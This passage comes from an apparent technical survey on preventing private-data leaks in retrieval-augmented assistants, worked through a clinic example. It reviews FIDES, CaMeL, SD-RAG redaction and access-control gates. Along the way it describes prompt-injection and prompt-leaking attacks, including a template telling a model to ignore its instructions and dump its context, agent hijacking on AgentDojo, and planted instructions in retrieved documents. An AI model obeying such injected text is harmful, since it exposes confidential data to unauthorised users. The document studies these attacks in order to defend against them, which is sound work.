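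The clinic could not copy this design directly because Bagdasarian and colleagues rely on a trusted user to describe the task, while the clinic's clerk both sets the task and asks the question. The clinic would have to write the task description, perhaps using "billing enquiries" for everyone in the clerk's role. But when the minimiser received only a broad domain, such as health care, instead of a specific task, the average share of private items withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without an attack. An explicit rule against disclosing doses would presumably help, but the minimiser is a language model and may still apply the rule wrongly.

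### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is an older approach from computer security, in which every piece of data has a label that limits where it may go. Wutschitz and colleagues applied it to machine learning in 2023. In their scheme, a document's label lists the people who may read it. For a group of users U, let D_U be the documents that every member may read. A system f satisfies non-interference if, for any question x:

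when D_U = D′_U, f(x, D, U) and f(x, D′, U) have the same distribution

Strict separation means that changing a document a group may not read has no effect on the answers the group receives. A RAG system achieves this if it searches only D_U, the documents the group may read. Wutschitz and colleagues compared this approach with several ways of fine-tuning models on two collections of scientific articles, and found that retrieval best combined useful answers with strict separation.

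A system that withholds data before the model answers leaves out what the requester may not read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents that must combine data with different labels. Anything the agent derives from several sources inherits the restrictions of all of them. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. A second label records whether the data is trusted, and one untrusted source makes the result untrusted. Nobody can reliably trace which parts of the context influenced a model's output, so the output takes on the labels of everything in the context.

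This quickly becomes restrictive. Suppose the clerk and the doctor may read the billing note, but only the doctor and the nurse may read the appointment note. If the model has both notes in its context, only the doctor may receive its answer, even if that answer is just "£140" from the billing note.

Costa and colleagues designed an agent called FIDES to reduce this problem. When a tool returns data that would add restrictions to the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. A separate model with no access to tools can read the contents and return a result in a fixed format, such as yes or no. Before each tool call, a program checks the data's labels and blocks any message to a person who isn't allowed to read its contents. With correct labels, this check could have stopped the Gemini calendar attack, because it would have blocked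 the agent from writing private meetings into an event that the attacker could see.

The fixed formats could help in deciding when to send Anna Reyes a reminder. The separate model could read the appointment note and answer only whether she will be at home before May. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, so the clinic might let the clerk have it. However, three well-chosen yes-or-no answers can identify one of eight doses, so limiting each answer is not enough if the clerk can choose the questions.

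Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent based on GPT-4o and 21 times against FIDES with its label checks switched off. With the checks on, the benchmark's scorer recorded three successes, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after inspecting them by hand and reported none.

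The FIDES test result is less general than it looks, because fields were marked as untrusted if the benchmark contained an attack that used them. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not that an organisation could label its data correctly without knowing where attacks would come from. In addition, most of the attacks aimed to hijack the agent, and FIDES hid data in variables during the test only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential.

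The checks also prevented the agents from completing many legitimate tasks. The table gives the percentage completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Environment | Unprotected agent | Same agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding data in variables recovered some of the loss in every environment except travel, where the checks seldom interfered and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Unlike a better general model asked to keep secrets, a better model inside FIDES makes the system more useful while a fixed program still enforces the rule.

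CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes a similar approach. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how, in CaMeL, one model turns the trusted user's request into a short program before any outside text arrives. A second model extracts values from that text, and each value carries a record of its source and permitted readers. A policy then allows or denies each tool call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces CaMeL and FIDES to the "Dual LLM" pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023 to keep untrusted text away from the planning model.

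Cherubin and Paverd observe that CaMeL and FIDES protect honest users from hostile documents, whereas their own design assumes trusted documents and stops hostile users from taking control of the model that writes the answer. The clinic needs both protections, and it must also keep the clerk from learning the dose. By default, FIDES checks labels before tool calls but not before replying to the user, so the clinic would have to add a check on the reply. Costa and colleagues' model allows such a check.

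FIDES also permits some indirect leaks. Costa and colleagues prove that it can prevent the agent from passing on protected data directly, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent uses and in what order. If the assistant postpones reminders only for patients in hospital, a clerk who notices a postponement can guess that the patient is in hospital. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive to prevent every such leak, because that would require blocking nearly all outgoing actions once the agent had read anything confidential.

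Declassification is security researchers' term for a deliberate decision to let more people read something. When a redactor masks the dose in the appointment note and the clinic then relabels the result so the clerk can read it, the clinic has declassified the rest of the note. No label check can confirm that this was safe, because the check relies on the new label. The clinic has to trust the redactor to have removed the dose and anything that would reveal it.

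## Redaction by a second language model: how SD-RAG works and what it achieved

SD-RAG uses a second language model for redaction. Al Masoud and colleagues released the design in January 2026. It lets an organisation write each disclosure rule, or "constraint", in plain language, such as "hide specific doses of medicine". A program that searches for fixed patterns can mask "15 mg", but it needs another pattern for "six tablets every Sunday". A language model should recognise both as doses, along with wordings that nobody anticipated.

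A large organisation might have a hundred or more constraints, and a language model would take a long time to check every passage against all of them. Much of SD-RAG is therefore devoted to choosing the few constraints that matter for each question. If this step leaves out a constraint, the redactor never applies it.

### Attaching constraints to chunks

SD-RAG also uses search to choose constraints. When the clinic adds its documents, the embedding model converts each chunk and each constraint into a vector. A program then attaches every constraint to the N chunks most similar to it and stores the similarity scores. The operator fixes N in advance, so the number of attachments grows in proportion to the number of constraints.

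The redactor runs only after a question arrives. Al Masoud and colleagues chose this order partly because redaction takes a lot of computation, which would be wasted if the clinic dropped a constraint before anyone asked a question that needed it. Some constraints also depend on several passages at once. For example, the clinic may want to hide any link between a patient and an illness. If one chunk says Anna Reyes attends on Thursdays and another says the Thursday sessions are for psoriasis, each is harmless alone, but together they reveal her diagnosis. The redactor can detect and remove that link only if it processes both chunks together.

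A fixed N causes trouble when a constraint applies to a large part of the store. If 10,000 of the clinic's notes contain a dose and N is 50, at least 9,950 of them are not attached to the dose constraint. A question that retrieves only such notes will not retrieve the constraint, and the doses will reach the answering model. The clinic could raise N as its archive grows, or attach a constraint to every chunk above some level of similarity, but either change would give the next step more candidates to sort through.

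### Choosing constraints for a question

When the clerk asks what Anna Reyes owes, the retriever fetches chunks in the usual way. SD-RAG then takes four steps:

1. It looks up the constraints attached to each retrieved chunk.
2. It merges them into one list of candidates.
3. It ranks the candidates with a scoring formula.
4. It keeps the top K and passes them to the redactor.

The redactor applies these K constraints to all the retrieved text, so the dose constraint can protect a note it is not attached to if another retrieved note brings it into the list.

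Al Masoud and colleagues compared five scoring formulas. In the table below, c is a constraint, q is the question, and d₁ to dₙ are the retrieved chunks. The last two columns show each formula's scores for two of the clinic's constraints, one about doses and one that says "hide patients' bank details". The scores use the invented vectors from the earlier retrieval example, where the question is (2, 1), the billing note is (3, 1) and the appointment note is (1, 1). The dose constraint is (5, 6), the bank constraint is (6, 1) and the joined text of the two notes is (3, 2).

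| Ranking by similarity to | Formula | Dose constraint | Bank constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All retrieved chunks joined together | sim(c, d₁ + … + dₙ as one text) | 0.959 | 0.912 |
| The question | sim(c, q) | 0.916 | 0.956 |
| The closest chunk | maxⱼ sim(c, dⱼ) | 0.996 | 0.988 |
| The chunks on average | (1/n) Σⱼ sim(c, dⱼ) | 0.923 | 0.901 |
| The chunks on average, weighted by their relevance to the question | (1/n) Σⱼ sim(dⱼ, q) × sim(c, dⱼ) | 0.893 | 0.875 |

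If K were 1, four of the formulas would keep the dose constraint. Ranking by the question would instead keep the bank constraint, because the clerk asked about money, and the dose would reach the answering model. This could happen without the clerk intending it, because the appointment note contains a dose whatever the question is about.

To compare the formulas, Al Masoud and colleagues built one store of 639 chunks with 120 constraints and set N to 50. They measured recall at K, the share of the constraints that should apply that made it into the top K:

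R@K = (applicable constraints in the top K) / (all applicable constraints)

They also measured average precision, which is higher when a formula ranks the applicable constraints near the top. They prioritized recall because they consider missing a constraint worse than applying one unnecessarily. Ranking by the closest chunk did worst, probably because a constraint can closely match a chunk that has little to do with the question. The weighted average did best, slightly ahead of the plain average. Recall improved under every formula as K increased.

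The 639 chunks came from 20 short articles, about 32 chunks each, so 50 attachments were enough to cover every chunk of the article a constraint was written for. The comparison therefore could not test constraints that apply to thousands of chunks.

The weighted average performed well, but it may have a weakness because its score depends on the question. Suppose the clerk rewords the question to focus on payment, and its vector becomes (3, −1). The retriever still returns the same two notes, but the bank constraint now scores 0.577 and the dose constraint 0.563. With K at 1, the redactor would no longer hide the dose. Al Masoud and colleagues did not test whether a user could cause this deliberately, and a clerk who cannot see the scores would have to find such a wording by trial and error. The formulas that leave out q don't entirely remove the problem, since the question still determines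 which chunks the retriever fetches and so which constraints become candidates.

A clinic with ten constraints could apply all of them to every request. Selecting constraints is necessary only when the list is too long for that.

### Masking and rephrasing

SD-RAG next joins the retrieved chunks into one text, up to a set length, and gives it to the redactor with the chosen constraints and a few worked examples. It leaves the clerk's question out of the redactor's prompt to satisfy the prompt sanitization principle. If there are too many constraints for one prompt, the redactor applies them in batches.

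For the clinic, the joined text would be "Anna Reyes, visit of 4 March: £140, unpaid. Anna Reyes saw Dr Holm on 4 March. Methotrexate, 15 mg once a week." Suppose the two constraints are to hide doses and to hide diagnoses, and the redactor handles them one at a time.

In extractive redaction, or masking, the model lists the exact phrases that each constraint covers. For doses, it should list "15 mg once a week". For diagnoses, it might list nothing, because the note doesn't name an illness, or "Methotrexate", because doctors prescribe that drug for only a limited range of conditions. After the last batch, a program replaces all the listed phrases at once. If the model listed only the dose, the answering model would receive this text: "Anna Reyes, visit of 4 March: £140, unpaid. Anna Reyes saw Dr Holm on 4 March. Methotrexate, REDACTED."

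In periphrastic redaction, or rephrasing, the model rewrites the whole text to satisfy one batch of constraints, then rewrites the result to satisfy the next. After the dose constraint, the text might read: "Anna Reyes saw Dr Holm on 4 March and owes £140 for the visit. She takes methotrexate." After the diagnosis constraint, the last sentence might become "She takes a regular medicine."

The two methods tend to fail in different ways. Masking always works from the original text, so the model never has to interpret placeholders left by an earlier batch, and Al Masoud and colleagues found this less prone to error. Masking also can't change the bill to £104, because the program only removes phrases. However, if the program looks for exact matches and the model lists "15mg weekly" instead of the phrase in the note, the dose stays in the text. Rephrasing doesn't leave an obvious gap where the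 dose used to be, but each rewrite can drop or alter something, and the next rewrite will repeat the mistake. A rewrite such as "She takes a low weekly dose of methotrexate" also omits the number but still tells the clerk that the dose is low.

### The experiment

Al Masoud and colleagues found no suitable collection of documents, so they created one with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. They asked it for topics that would involve sensitive information, and for the kinds each was likely to contain. For a medical record, these might be patients' names and specific doses. Gemini then wrote a short article on each topic and listed the sensitive items it had included.

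Gemini also wrote questions and reference answers about each article. A keyword search found which constraints each question and answer touched on, Gemini removed the sensitive items from both, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The resulting questions concern protected information but have useful answers that don't disclose it. For example, someone might ask what medicines a patient takes, and the reference answer might be that one controls blood pressure and another prevents clots.

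The 20 articles contain about 13,600 tokens, or roughly 680 each. Because one model both chose the sensitive categories and wrote the text to fit them, the sensitive items are probably easier to recognise than they would be in a real archive. A doctor might write "MTX 15 wkly", for example, which a redactor would have to recognise as a dose.

The main test compared masking and rephrasing with the single-prompt design, in which the answering model receives the constraints, the unredacted text and the question together. Each article formed a separate store. If each store held only the constraints for its own article, SD-RAG had about six to choose from, so the main test provides little evidence of how well it selects constraints from a long list.

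The researchers ran every method with two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3 8B. They compressed both to about four bits per parameter so that they would run on modest hardware. For the attack, they wrote one template by hand, containing an instruction to ignore the model's other instructions and output everything in its context.

### How they scored the answers

The privacy score of an answer A is the share of relevant constraints that the answer satisfies. If R is the set of constraints relevant to the question and S is the set that the answer satisfies:

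P(A) = |R ∩ S| / |R|

Suppose someone asks which cardiologist a patient saw and where, and there are two constraints, one to hide patients' names and one to hide doctors' names. An answer that names the doctor but not the patient satisfies one of the two and scores 0.5. A program checks each constraint by searching the answer for "witness words", the sensitive items that the constraint covers in that article. Here it finds the doctor's name, so it counts the constraint on doctors' names as broken.

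The completeness score measures how much permitted information the answer contains. Llama-3 8B breaks both the answer and the model answer into separate facts. An embedding model then compares each fact gᵢ in the model answer with every fact aⱼ in the system's answer, takes the highest similarity, and averages these values over the m facts in the model answer:

C(A) = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(gᵢ, aⱼ)

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Raising one tends to lower the other, since a system that refused every question would get a perfect privacy score but do poorly on the other.

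### What redaction achieved

The results below are averages over both models.

| Method | Attack | Privacy score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | No | 0.502 | 0.689 |
| Single prompt | Yes | 0.199 | 0.583 |
| Rephrasing | No | 0.729 | 0.622 |
| Rephrasing | Yes | 0.585 | 0.584 |
| Masking | No | 0.827 | 0.598 |
| Masking | Yes | 0.779 | 0.582 |

Al Masoud and colleagues report an improvement of up to 58%, which means 58 percentage points. Under attack, the single prompt scored 0.199 and masking scored 0.779, nearly four times as high. The share of relevant constraints that answers broke fell from 80% to 22%.

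A gap this large is unlikely to be due to the particular questions chosen, even with only 20 articles. It is also expected from the argument for withholding data. The attack generally made the answering model repeat its context in all three designs, but only the single-prompt design included the original text in that context.

With the single prompt, the models also broke about half the relevant constraints when there was no attack. They were small, compressed models from 2024, which explains at least some of this. Taraz and colleagues got far better results by giving newer models a strong, specific instruction, although their task was different. Al Masoud and colleagues argue that the benefits of SD-RAG should carry over to larger models because the method doesn't depend on which model an organisation uses. A stronger redactor would probably miss fewer sensitive items, but a stronger answering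 model would also follow the constraints in its prompt more reliably. The 32-point advantage that masking had without an attack could therefore shrink or grow, and only a test with current models would show which.

### How much the redactor missed

Masking was clearly better than the single prompt, but it may not be good enough for the clinic. Even without an attack, its privacy score was 0.827, which means that answers broke about 17% of the relevant constraints. If those results carried over to the clinic, its clerks would regularly see doses without trying to.

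These leaks could come from either SD-RAG's ranking step or its redactor. If the ranking step selected 95% of the constraints that should apply, and the redactor correctly applied 90% of those, the system would enforce about 86% of the constraints that should apply (0.95 × 0.90). The published scores combine the two kinds of error, so a clinic can't tell from them whether it would gain more from a better ranking formula or a better redactor.

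Masking's privacy score fell by 5 points under attack, although the redactor never received the attacker's instructions. This is probably because an ordinary answer uses only part of the redacted text, while the attack makes the model output nearly all of it, including sensitive items that the redactor missed and an ordinary answer would have left out. The score under attack is therefore a better measure of how well the redactor removed sensitive items.

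It may still be too generous. With a single prompt, the answering model received the unredacted text, but the attack exposed only 80% of the protected categories. Either the model sometimes failed to repeat the relevant part, or the retriever had not fetched it. If the attack exposed the same proportion of what the redactor missed, masking left about 28% of the relevant constraints unenforced (0.221 ÷ 0.801), and rephrasing left about 52%. These are rough estimates because the attack may not work equally well on redacted and unredacted text.

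An average also does not show how the errors are distributed. A privacy score of 0.8 could mean that every answer broke one constraint in five, or that four answers in five were perfect and the rest disclosed everything. The published results do not separate categories of information, although a clinic might tolerate occasional leaks of appointment times but none of diagnoses.

### Leaks that keywords cannot detect

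The witness words for the dose constraint would include "15 mg". An answer that gives the dose as "fifteen milligrams", "six of the 2.5 mg tablets" or "a bit more than the usual starting dose" might contain none of the witness words, and the program would count the constraint as satisfied. The true privacy scores are therefore probably lower than the reported ones.

This weakness should favour rephrasing, which changes a passage's wording but can easily preserve its meaning. Masking either removes a phrase or leaves it unchanged, so a keyword search catches most of its failures. Masking still scored higher, so better scoring would probably widen its lead.

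*VAGUE‐Gate* (2025) evaluates a related design using two scores. The design removes less useful words from the retrieved text, then has a model paraphrase the rest at increased randomness, sometimes repeatedly. One score measures how much sensitive wording survives. The other is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how much sensitive meaning survives. At one setting, leakage of wording fell by 70% and the rating fell by 1.8 points, out of a possible 4. The two figures are on different scales, but reporting both makes it harder for a redactor to look safe when it has only reworded the sensitive text.

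The design also comes with a formal guarantee, local differential privacy, which SD-RAG lacks. A randomised redactor M provides it at level ε if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any possible output y:

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y]

The test used ε = 0.3, so no output could be more than about 1.35 times as likely to come from one input as from another. If this guarantee covered whole passages, a redacted bill for £140 would look almost the same as one for £500 and could hardly help answer the clerk's question. But the system kept 91% of ordinary RAG's faithfulness, which suggests that the guarantee covers smaller pieces of text. If so, it would give much weaker protection to a dose that the clerk could work out from several words together.

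### What the completeness score shows

Without an attack, completeness fell from 0.689 with a single prompt to 0.622 with rephrasing and 0.598 with masking. Al Masoud and colleagues conclude that redaction also discards some useful, non-sensitive information, and that masking discards more of it. In the clinic, a redactor told to hide doses might over-block by masking every number in the text, including the £140 that the clerk is entitled to receive.

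The size of the loss is hard to interpret because the formula gives partial credit for missing facts. If the reference answer says that Anna Reyes owes £140 and that her visit was on 4 March, an answer that mentions only the £140 contains half the facts. But the formula compares the missing fact with the closest one available, and an embedding model might give the two statements a similarity of 0.6 because both concern the same patient's visit. The answer would then score (1 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.8. Similarity also depends little on whether details are right. "Anna Reyes owes £410" would probably score almost as well as the correct amount, so the test might not detect that rephrasing had changed it.

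The results under attack suggest that this is a real problem. All three methods scored about 0.58 when the model had stopped answering questions and was repeating its context. Al Masoud and colleagues explain that the reference answers include as little as possible about sensitive matters, so they don't closely resemble the text of the articles, redacted or not. But if repeated context scores 0.58, an answer to an ordinary question that scores 0.60 may not be very useful. Without an attack, masking scored only 0.016 higher than it did under attack, rephrasing 0.038 higher, and the single prompt 0.106 higher.

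These differences don't prove that masked answers were nearly useless, since repeated context can contain the right facts. Interpreting the scores requires a floor, meaning the score of an unrelated answer, such as a correct answer to a question about a different article. Al Masoud and colleagues do not report one. If the floor were 0.5, redaction would have removed almost half of the usefulness that the score can detect (0.091 of 0.189), compared with about 15% if it were 0.1.

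### Answering from summaries

Al Masoud and colleagues also tested whether an assistant would leak less if it worked from summaries. Their program groups chunks with similar meanings, and a language model summarises each group. The process repeats on the summaries, building a tree with up to three layers. All the summaries go into the store alongside the original chunks, and the retriever searches both in the same way.

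The researchers expected summaries to improve privacy for two reasons. Summaries tend to replace specific details with general statements, so "15 mg once a week" might become "regular medication". A summary can also bring together facts that seem harmless in separate chunks but jointly break a constraint, which gives the redactor a chance to detect them.

They tested this with rephrasing and Llama-3 8B on all 20 articles, building a separate tree for each article.

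| Text available to the retriever | Privacy score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Original chunks only | 0.739 | 0.637 |
| Original chunks and summaries | 0.749 | 0.623 |
| Summaries only | 0.813 | 0.535 |

Adding summaries to the original chunks made almost no difference. Using only summaries raised the privacy score by 7 points but lowered completeness by 10, which put it below the level of the repeated context in the main test. Summaries alone would serve the billing clerk badly, because the amount on one patient's bill is the kind of detail a summary leaves out.

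### The extra time

The single prompt needs one model call. SD-RAG needs at least two, because the redactor must finish before the answering model can start. If it applies K constraints in batches of b, the total number of calls is:

1 + ⌈K / b⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With 20 constraints in batches of five, the system makes four redaction calls and one answering call. A clinic that raises K to avoid missing constraints will have to either wait longer for answers or use larger batches, which work only if the redactor can apply more constraints at once.

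Masking took longer on average than rephrasing, which surprised Al Masoud and colleagues because the model writes only a few short phrases when masking, instead of a whole text. They think this is partly due to the formal grammar they used to make the model produce a list. At every token, the software has to rule out continuations that would break the format. But without the grammar, a badly formatted list would mean running the prompt again.

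The SD-RAG paper calls the added delay over the single prompt "not dramatic", even on a T4, a modest graphics processor. However, the articles were only about 680 tokens long. A clinic that retrieves long letters would give the redactor much more to read and, if it rephrases the text, to rewrite. *VAGUE‐Gate* reports an overhead of 240 milliseconds for its own paraphrasing design.

### One question, one attempt

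The original paper claimed strong resilience to prompt injection in general, but the later published version is more careful. Its title limits the claim to "single-turn prompt-leaking attacks", and its abstract describes an outside attacker who uses a malicious template and asks one question. It calls the improvement promising and states that the privacy score is based on keywords. The headline figure is 58% in both versions.

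The narrower claim fits the experiment much better. Al Masoud and colleagues assumed that the retrieved documents contained no planted instructions, which could disable the redaction. They also assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the documents beforehand and could not identify people by combining answers. They used the same attack throughout, so the results don't show how well SD-RAG would resist an attacker who had studied it and tried to influence which constraints it selects.

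The limit to one question matters because SD-RAG redacts the text again for every request. A clerk who asks about Anna Reyes ten times gives the redactor ten chances to miss her dose. If it missed the dose 17% of the time, and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be:

1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.84

Real attempts would not be independent, because a redactor that removes "15 mg" once will usually remove it again. With its randomness turned off, it would produce the same output whenever the text and constraints were the same. But the clerk could still get a new result by rephrasing the question, which can change the chunks retrieved or the constraints selected. Repeated attempts are less of a threat to a system that gives the answering model the same redacted text every time.

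The clinic could get that consistency by redacting each note in advance, once for each role, and having someone check the copies before the assistant uses them. It would have to make redactions that might never be needed, repeat the work whenever a constraint changed, and find another way to handle facts that become sensitive only in combination. In return, the assistant would only have to determine which copy the clerk may read, instead of using a language model to decide what to hide while the clerk waited.

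## Access decided by fixed rules and document labels

Long before language models existed, file servers and databases could control which copy of a note a billing clerk opened. A program compares the clerk's identity with the file's permissions and gives the same answer every time. Thornton and colleagues argue that RAG systems should work this way too. In their view, a language model can describe what a document contains, but who should receive it is a policy decision that an accountable person or body must make in advance.

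The argument starts from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a disclosure respects privacy when it fits the norms of its setting. For example, a doctor may share a patient's dose with a nurse but not with a billing clerk. People can use the theory to test a disclosure against a norm, but somebody has to supply the norm. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, limits who may see a clinical record but doesn't specify which nurse in a given clinic may open Anna Reyes's. If nobody at the clinic has decided that, even a very capable model cannot find the answer in her notes.

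### Roles, attributes and relationships

The simplest scheme is role-based access control. An administrator gives each person a role and gives each document an access-control list of the roles that may receive it. For a user u and a document d:

permit if role(u) ∈ ACL(d)

The clinic can hire a new clerk without changing the permissions on any document, because the clerk gets whatever access the billing role allows. But roles are coarse, so if doctors may read clinical notes, every doctor may read every patient's notes.

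Attribute-based access control extends the rule to any recorded property of the person, the document or the circumstances. The clinic could let billing staff read invoices from their own branch during working hours. A program still makes the decision and gets the same result from the same facts, but someone has to keep all those facts accurate. A third type of rule uses relationships, such as letting a doctor open a patient's chart only if the clinic has assigned them that patient.

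### Checking before or after the search

A search engine that ranks text by meaning does not check permissions by itself. Windley (2026) writes in *Authorization Before Retrieval* that "Relevance Is Not Authorization", and argues that the application should check permissions because the application chooses what the model sees. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested retrieval without permission checks in a system shared by several tenants (separate customers whose documents sit in one store). Retrieval returned another tenant's data in 98–100% of their probes.

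Developers can check permissions before or after the search. A pre-filter limits the search to documents the requester may read. With a post-filter, the retriever fetches the highest-scoring chunks, and the filter then deletes those the requester may not read. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, the documentation of an open-source permission system, describes how to add document-level checks to a pipeline with any vector database.

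In the clinic, a post-filter would delete the appointment note and leave only the billing note. A pre-filter would return the next permitted document instead, which in a larger store might be another of Anna Reyes's bills. Developers using a post-filter can compensate by fetching more chunks than they need, but this does not always work. If the clerk may read one document in ten, and permission is unrelated to relevance, the chance that all of the top 20 results are forbidden is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The clerk would then get no answer even if a permitted document contained one.

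*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, reports that fetching first and filtering afterwards "still exposes unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries". It attributes the figure to *Authorization-First Retrieval* (Namboothiri, 2026), whose abstract does not mention it. The survey doesn't specify who sees the exposed text, so the figure could mean that forbidden chunks appeared among the search results, that they reached the answering model, or that a user read them.

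The first meaning seems most likely because Namboothiri mainly proposes that a system apply permissions before it defines the set of candidates to search. Under that proposal, a forbidden chunk in the candidate list is a failure even if a program later deletes it. A working post-filter would prevent the other two outcomes. Until the meaning is clear, the 86.1% figure is poor evidence that post-filters leak documents to users.

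A larger experiment supports this reading. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) compares ways of checking permissions on what an AI agent remembers. Without a check, forbidden items got into 82% of 100,000 contexts. None got into 200,000 contexts when permissions were applied before ranking, and none got past a post-filter. The post-filter method found just as much of the permitted evidence, because its window of 20 results was always large enough for the test's eight distracting items. Both methods found considerably more permitted evidence than the search without a check, where forbidden items took up places in the results.

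The order still matters for safety when programmers make mistakes. A post-filter, like any re-ranker or log before it, handles text that the requester is not allowed to read, so one missing line of code can let that text through. Liu and colleagues call late enforcement "far riskier" than early enforcement, and they support this partly with a result from Budigi and Sirigiri's *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026). According to the survey, row-level security reduced leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero.

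The 0.2% figure comes from an experiment in which Budigi and Sirigiri stored 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants and compared two designs. In one, the program searched the vectors, looked up the permissions in a separate table and merged the results in its own code. In the other, a single database query did all of this. They ran 1,000 simulated queries under conditions meant to imitate bugs in the merging code, so 0.2% means that two queries returned another tenant's documents. The rate depends on how often the simulation introduced a bug, so an organisation cannot use it to estimate how often its own filter will fail.

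The zero also needs a qualification. Row-level security normally means a rule stored with the table, which the database applies to every query even if the programmer forgets it. The query that Budigi and Sirigiri print lists the tenant and the permitted users among its own conditions, which a programmer could leave out. Their claim that nobody can forget the filter in their design would be true only if the database imposed it. Their design does leave fewer places for mistakes, since documents, vectors and permissions all sit in one system.

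### Permissions along a chain of links

Some retrievers follow links as well as comparing vectors. They store people, visits and medicines as points in a graph, find a starting point that matches the question, and then collect whatever is connected to it. If the clinic checked permissions only for the starting point, the retriever could answer the clerk's question by following links from the permitted billing note to Anna Reyes, then to the appointment note, and then to methotrexate.

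Xu and colleagues describe a defence called Retrieval Pivot, which checks authorisation at every hop. When the search reaches the appointment note, the defence would reject the note and not follow its links. This requires a correct label at every point the search visits, and a graph search can visit many. If 5% of labels were wrong, a search through ten points would meet at least one wrong label about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Some of those errors would cause the system to withhold too much rather than release too much, but Liu and colleagues report that defences for searches combining graphs and vectors remain vulnerable when 5–10% of labels are randomly corrupted.

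### Policies built into the vectors

Another group of designs enforces permissions through the similarity search. A trusted server applies a different secret transformation to the document vectors under each access policy. It transforms an authorised user's question in the same way as the documents under that user's policy, so the question matches only those documents. The organisation can then rent a database from an outside provider without giving the provider the original vectors.

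Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, describe several of these designs with one formula. Let e be a document's vector, with length 1. For a policy p, the database stores:

v = [Rₚe ; Maₚ], scaled to length 1

Rₚ is a secret rotation and aₚ is an "anchor", a vector of length 1 at right angles to every other policy's anchor. The semicolon joins the two lists of numbers into one, and M determines how much weight the anchor has. If a question q goes through the transformation for policy p, its similarity to a document under the same policy is:

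(cos(q, e) + M²) / (1 + M²)

For a document under a different policy p′, the anchors contribute nothing, and the similarity is:

(Rₚq · Rₚ′e) / (1 + M²)

The cosine is never below −1, so the lowest possible score under the same policy is (M² − 1)/(1 + M²). The highest possible score under a different policy is 1/(1 + M²). Every permitted document therefore ranks above every forbidden one whenever M² > 2. With M = 2, permitted documents score at least 0.6 and forbidden ones at most 0.2.

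The guarantee applies only to ranking. If the retriever always returns ten chunks and a policy covers only six, the other four will come from forbidden documents unless the retriever also rejects low-scoring chunks. This problem could not have appeared in the experiments because each of the nine policies tested covered 400 documents.

Nouyep and colleagues tested three published access-control mechanisms, and a combination of two of them, on medical documents. Without access control, every query returned at least one forbidden document, and about 86% of the returned chunks were forbidden. With nine policies of equal size, picking chunks at random would give about 89%. The similarity between this share of chunks and the 86.1% of queries is a coincidence. With any of the mechanisms, no query returned a forbidden document, and the search found as many relevant permitted documents as a search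 that removed forbidden documents beforehand.

The mechanisms did much less to protect the vectors themselves. An attacker with a few hundred original vectors and their transformed versions could learn the transformation well enough to recover other original vectors. With 200 to 1,800 such pairs, the attacker could also forge a question that retrieved another policy's documents. These attacks require unusual access. Nouyep and colleagues assume that the attacker gets the pairs by colluding with the database provider, and that a forger can bypass the server that normally transforms the questions.

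The provider can work out which documents share a policy from the stored vectors alone. A standard clustering program sorted the vectors into the correct groups almost perfectly, because each secret transformation moves its documents to a different region of the space. A clinic using this method could hide the words of its psychiatric notes from the provider but still reveal which stored items were psychiatric notes. A clinic that runs its own database gains little from these mechanisms, since an ordinary pre-filter separates the policies equally well.

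### Privacy Conductor

The designs above enforce a policy written by somebody else. Thornton and colleagues' Privacy Conductor, released in October 2026, specifies what that policy should contain. It places a gate between the assistant and the document store. A policy authority, which may be a person, an organisation or a law, determines the label for each document. Thornton and colleagues also test what happens when the labels are wrong.

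The label has about a dozen fields, but the gate bases its decision on only three facts from it. The first is the access-control list, which names roles such as "doctor" and never individuals. The second is whom the document is about. The third is its sensitivity tier, which is one of seven: public, internal, basic personal identifiers, standard clinical, sensitive clinical, financial and employment. For the last five tiers, the requester needs both a permitted role and an authorised relationship with the person concerned, which the clinic records in a separate list. The remaining fields explain the decision or record where the document came from.

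When the assistant asks for documents on a requester's behalf, the gate makes four checks and stops at the first failure:

1. The requester has an active role.
2. That role is valid in the setting where the requester is using it.
3. The role appears on the document's access-control list.
4. If the document is about a person and its tier requires an assignment, the requester has one for that person.

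The gate permits the document only if every check passes. The second check refuses a doctor who is acting as an administrator, because the doctor's role gives authority only for medical work. In the clinic, the labels might look like this.

| Document | Tier | Permitted roles | Decision for the billing clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment note | Standard clinical | Doctor, nurse | Deny |
| Billing note | Financial | Billing specialist | Permit if the clerk is assigned to Anna Reyes |
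| Monitor leaflet | Public | All | Permit |

A search component first uses the vectors to list document identifiers. The gate then checks the labels, roles and assignments, and the store releases the text of permitted documents to the assistant only after this check. The gate does not read the clerk's question or the leaflet, but a permitted leaflet can still carry planted instructions to the answering model. The assistant has no access rights of its own and uses the requester's, so it cannot become David C's confused deputy by opening a note that the clerk may not read.

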